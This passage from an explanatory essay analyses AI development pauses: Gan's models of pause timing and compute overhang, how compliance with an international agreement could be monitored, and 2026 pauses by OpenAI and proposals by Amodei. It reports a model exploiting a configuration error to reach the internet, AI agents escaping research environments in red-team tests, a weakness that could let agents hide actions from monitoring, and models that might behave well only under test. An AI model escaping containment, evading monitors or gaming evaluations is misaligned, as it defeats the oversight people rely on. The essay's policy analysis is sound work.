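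Later pauses are worth less. By around month 16 of the 18, the current model is already very dangerous and there is less future danger to reduce, so another month of waiting does more harm than good. The exact date depends on how the company uses the computing power freed from capability research. A pause is worthwhile until month 16.7 if that power goes to safety research, but only until month 14.8 if the company uses all its computing power to serve customers.

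### If computing power keeps growing

In the simple case, the company resumes at its old speed. But in Gan's scenario its computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, so after a year it has four times as much. It can use the extra power to develop AI faster or to do more safety research.

Suppose the company moves faster after a pause and safety research achieves nothing. A one-year pause at the start then lowers the risk from 75% to about 70%, because the company waits while its model is fairly harmless and afterwards spends less time with the dangerous ones. A delay can therefore lower the eventual probability of catastrophe even if nobody uses it for safety, at least if it begins before about month 13.

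This result depends on the assumption that a given improvement is equally dangerous at any speed. If making an improvement twice as fast also made it twice as dangerous, the same pause would raise the risk to about 78%, with Gan's other figures unchanged. Opponents of a pause mean this possibility when they warn of a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ends.

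The company could also keep to its original speed after the pause. With four times the computing power, it would need only an eighth of that power for capability research, instead of half, and could use the rest for safety. Gan calls this "learn-then-replay" and uses it to ask whether a regulator can promise both to limit the hazard rate to about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and to keep development no more than a year behind its full-speed schedule. A longer delay might let a rival catch up.

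To keep the first promise, safety researchers have to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. If all the computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the total is about 17 months. The second promise allows 30 months for everything. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

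Learn-then-replay can keep them if the research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, it reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed level, seven and a half months of preparation are enough, and customers lose about 4% of the value of five years' service. Knowing how well safety research works would therefore shorten the pause and reduce the loss to customers. Gan cites the AI executive Dario Amodei's view that today's models make such research far more productive, but notes that this does not give a regulator a number to rely on.

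### Do safety researchers need the newest models?

Participants in the 2023 debate disagreed on this question. That March, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to *Pause For Thought*, the debate's organisers could not find anyone to defend that proposal. After six months, the world would be more or less where it started, possibly with a compute overhang.

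Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, thought that safety researchers learn mainly by testing their ideas on advanced models, and that their work would stall if they could use nothing stronger than GPT-4. She cited the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had little to experiment on and relied mostly on theory. She thought much of that theory was wrong and still misleads people. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom's early work got some things right and described roughly the direction safety research later took.

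The history is weak evidence for either side. The field was tiny before 2020, so its slow progress may have been due more to a lack of people than a lack of models. And a pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, which they had barely begun to study.

Some participants drew a different conclusion from Belrose's point. They argued that if better models make safety research more productive, people should save the pause until just before AI becomes dangerous. Alexander calls this a surgical pause. But nobody may know when that moment has come. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, and a pause that starts during those months may already be too late.

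Gan also estimates how much the timing matters. In one version of the model, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. The best time for a one-year pause is just after month nine, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. If only one of the two changes occurs, waiting gains almost nothing. So even if Belrose was right about the newest models, pausing early might lose only a few percentage points, while pausing too late could lose most of the benefit.

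Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, did not sign the 2023 letter. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes his explanation that models at the time could not act coherently in the world or do much deception or hacking. By 2026 he thought that had changed, and he called the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. This is essentially the argument for a surgical pause, plus the claim that the right time has arrived.

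### Good management or more time?

One writer in an online discussion thinks that who runs a pause matters more than how long it lasts. The writer would prefer a one-year pause run by a leading safety researcher to a three-year pause run by the average head of an AI laboratory. The writer expects AI systems to do most of the safety research during a late pause. Managers would have to decide how capable a system they could trust with that work, and good managers might make progress more than ten times as fast as bad ones.

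The writer illustrated the choice with three systems. The weakest makes research 10 times as fast and carries an existential risk of 0.2% a year. The next is 20 times as fast at 1% a year, and the strongest is 40 times as fast at 5% a year. If the necessary work would take 20 years at the ordinary pace, the weakest system would finish it in two years at a total risk of 0.4%, the next in one year at 1%, and the strongest in six months at 2.5%. A manager can therefore choose the safest system only with at least two years available. Good management and a longer pause each make the other more useful, so treating them as alternatives is misleading.

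In Gan's simple case, the total saving from a pause of d months is

(1 − e^(−md))·(A − w/m)

Doubling the speed of learning, m, affects the first factor as much as doubling the length of the pause. It also halves w/m, the risk from waiting for a given amount of knowledge. Near the start this risk is tiny, so faster learning and a longer pause are almost equally valuable. The argument for managing the pause well is stronger later, when waiting is dangerous, or if a longer pause is politically impossible.

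However, Gan doubts that more computing power alone would make research ten times as fast. Moving all computing power to safety would give safety researchers 20 times their usual amount, but in the model they would learn only 2.7 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would have to come from better ideas, better judgement or more useful AI assistants.

A commenter disagreed with the writer for a more basic reason. The commenter thinks the safety problem is so hard that if governments fix the length of a pause in advance, everyone will probably die right after it ends. The pause would then be valuable only as a pure delay, so three years would be worth three times as much as one, whoever is in charge. The two disagree mostly about how likely the preparation is to succeed, and someone who puts that chance near zero has little reason to care how the pause is managed.

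### Is everyone still waiting?

People need to check whether everyone is keeping to the delay and, separately, whether the danger has fallen. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres without learning whether AI has become safer, and researchers might solve the safety problem while a rival secretly breaks the agreement.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models an agreement between two countries to stop making AI more capable while continuing safety research. The AI Futures Project has proposed one such agreement, Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and resume in 2040.

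In the model, one country starts six months ahead of the other. If the follower broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. This is twice the original lead because the follower makes most of its progress by copying the leader, and copying becomes harder as the gap closes. The leader would have those 12 months to discover the violation and restart its programme.

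The time available shrinks even if both countries obey the rules. Their models stay the same, but their computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. After one year of compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months.

Gan estimates how much monitoring is needed by giving each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperation, 3.2 for a successful secret breakout and 1.0 for an open race. If one country discovers that the other is cheating, it restarts and they race. Cheating is unattractive if the chance of discovery in time is at least 32%, because its average payoff is then no higher than the 2.5 for cooperating. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to discover violations faster, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring.

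| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile just before month 19. If both countries also carry out the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. Halving the price of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, but doubling the price makes an agreement impossible from the start. All of these periods are much shorter than the five years in Plan A.

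The growth of computing power causes the problem, so an agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would remove it in this model. Both sides would have to give up more, since chips have many other uses. Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at the basic monitoring price.

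Monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating would still miss 68% of breakouts until it was too late. Governments might reasonably want a 90% chance of discovery. On the first day, that level of monitoring would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

Both of Gan's papers are preprints, and their figures depend on assumptions, mainly the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's illustrative payoffs. In the basic version of the agreement model, the risk of catastrophe is 10% with cooperation and 40% in a race. With the main scenario's risks, a race instead carries an 80% risk at first. A country that discovered cheating would then rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart is not believable until six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. The agreement can work only from about month 6 to month 10. In a version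 with a 25% risk at full speed, the agreement can last only about three days at the basic monitoring price.

The model also assumes that the paused leader is decisively defeated if the follower overtakes it, although in Gan's own simulation the leader still finishes first after restarting on schedule. The 19-month figure is therefore not a forecast. It is more convincing that a compliant pause generally becomes harder to sustain as computing power grows, because this does not depend on the exact payoffs.

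Checking compliance may also be harder than counting chips. Under a pause that permits safety research, inspectors have to confirm that the work is safety research, but much safety research also makes AI more capable. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei acknowledges that verifying authoritarian states' compliance with an agreement would be difficult.

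### Has the danger fallen?

Inspectors could confirm that both countries had fully complied with a pause without learning how much it had reduced the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's model, that chance is 80% in a race and 7% if both countries pause for two years. The 7% figure assumes that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes developing its AI. If the follower instead continues to the end, with slower safety research than the leader's, the chance after the same pause is 79%.

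People also cannot measure the danger by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. A year or two without one would be only weak evidence that the risk is low, as is the case with the decades without nuclear war.

Good evidence of success would be valuable because it would let people know when to stop waiting. In the earlier example, successful preparation would cut a 20% risk to 15%. Suppose that preparation has a 30% chance of success in each two-year period, and that each period adds 0.2 percentage points of background risk. If people can recognise success, they wait less than seven years on average, and the total risk is about 15.7%. If they cannot, their best plan is to wait a fixed 12 years, and the risk is about 16.8%. A reliable test would therefore lower the risk by about a percentage point and nearly halve the average wait.

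A poor test is much less useful. Suppose it passes 95% of successful preparations but also 40% of failed ones. A pass after the first two years would then mean only about an even chance that the preparation had worked.

For AI the problem may be worse, because a model might detect a test and behave well only while people are watching. Alexander describes how this possibility divided supporters of a pause in 2023. Some wanted governments to stop the most advanced AI until they had set up an agency to test new models. Others feared that a deceptive model would pass the agency's tests, or would be too dangerous even to test, and saw a total stop as the only option.

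The first group's pause had an unusually clear end, since anyone can see whether an agency exists, but an agency is useful only if its tests work. Those who wanted a total stop had no such clear end. If no test can be trusted, people have no good evidence for resuming, and the pause may become indefinite or end for political reasons.

### Two cases from 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some succeeded. It repaired the flaws the agents had found,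 improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

This pause had a narrow purpose, and the test suited that purpose. The pause also needed to achieve very little because it lasted only 11 days, which add about 0.003 percentage points of risk at a background risk of 0.1% a year.

It is less clear how much safer the repairs made the world. Fixing known flaws makes escape harder, but the agents may have missed others. Two teams searching separately could provide a rough estimate of how many. If each found 20 flaws and 10 were the same, the simplest calculation gives 40 in total, with 10 still undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, since some flaws are hard for anyone to find. Better containment also does not show that the models have become less inclined to escape.

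OpenAI decided for itself when to resume frontier training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, had separately reviewed the company's internal systems earlier that year. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

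Amodei wants a much longer delay with a broader purpose. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of AI, though not to stop training models, and to "make wise use of the time we gain". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if people used it to advance alignment. He also wants time for testing, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and what he calls operational excellence.

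Amodei relies mainly on outside evaluators for evidence. They would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess whether its models are aligned. The first two tasks mostly concern compliance, and only the third bears directly on whether the danger has fallen. It is also the hardest, because there is no agreed measure of alignment. Amodei says that companies should take "adequate time", but the published accounts of his plan do not specify a result that would show when the time had been adequate. Similarly, the American bishops accepted nuclear deterrence as a step towards disarmament without setting a deadline.

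In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they are willing to hold a model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a delay can lower the chance of disaster, but we still wouldn't know how much a year would lower it.

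The follow-up essay also proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit, unlike a pause, need not have an end date, but regulators would still need evidence that the danger had fallen whenever a company asked them to raise the limit.
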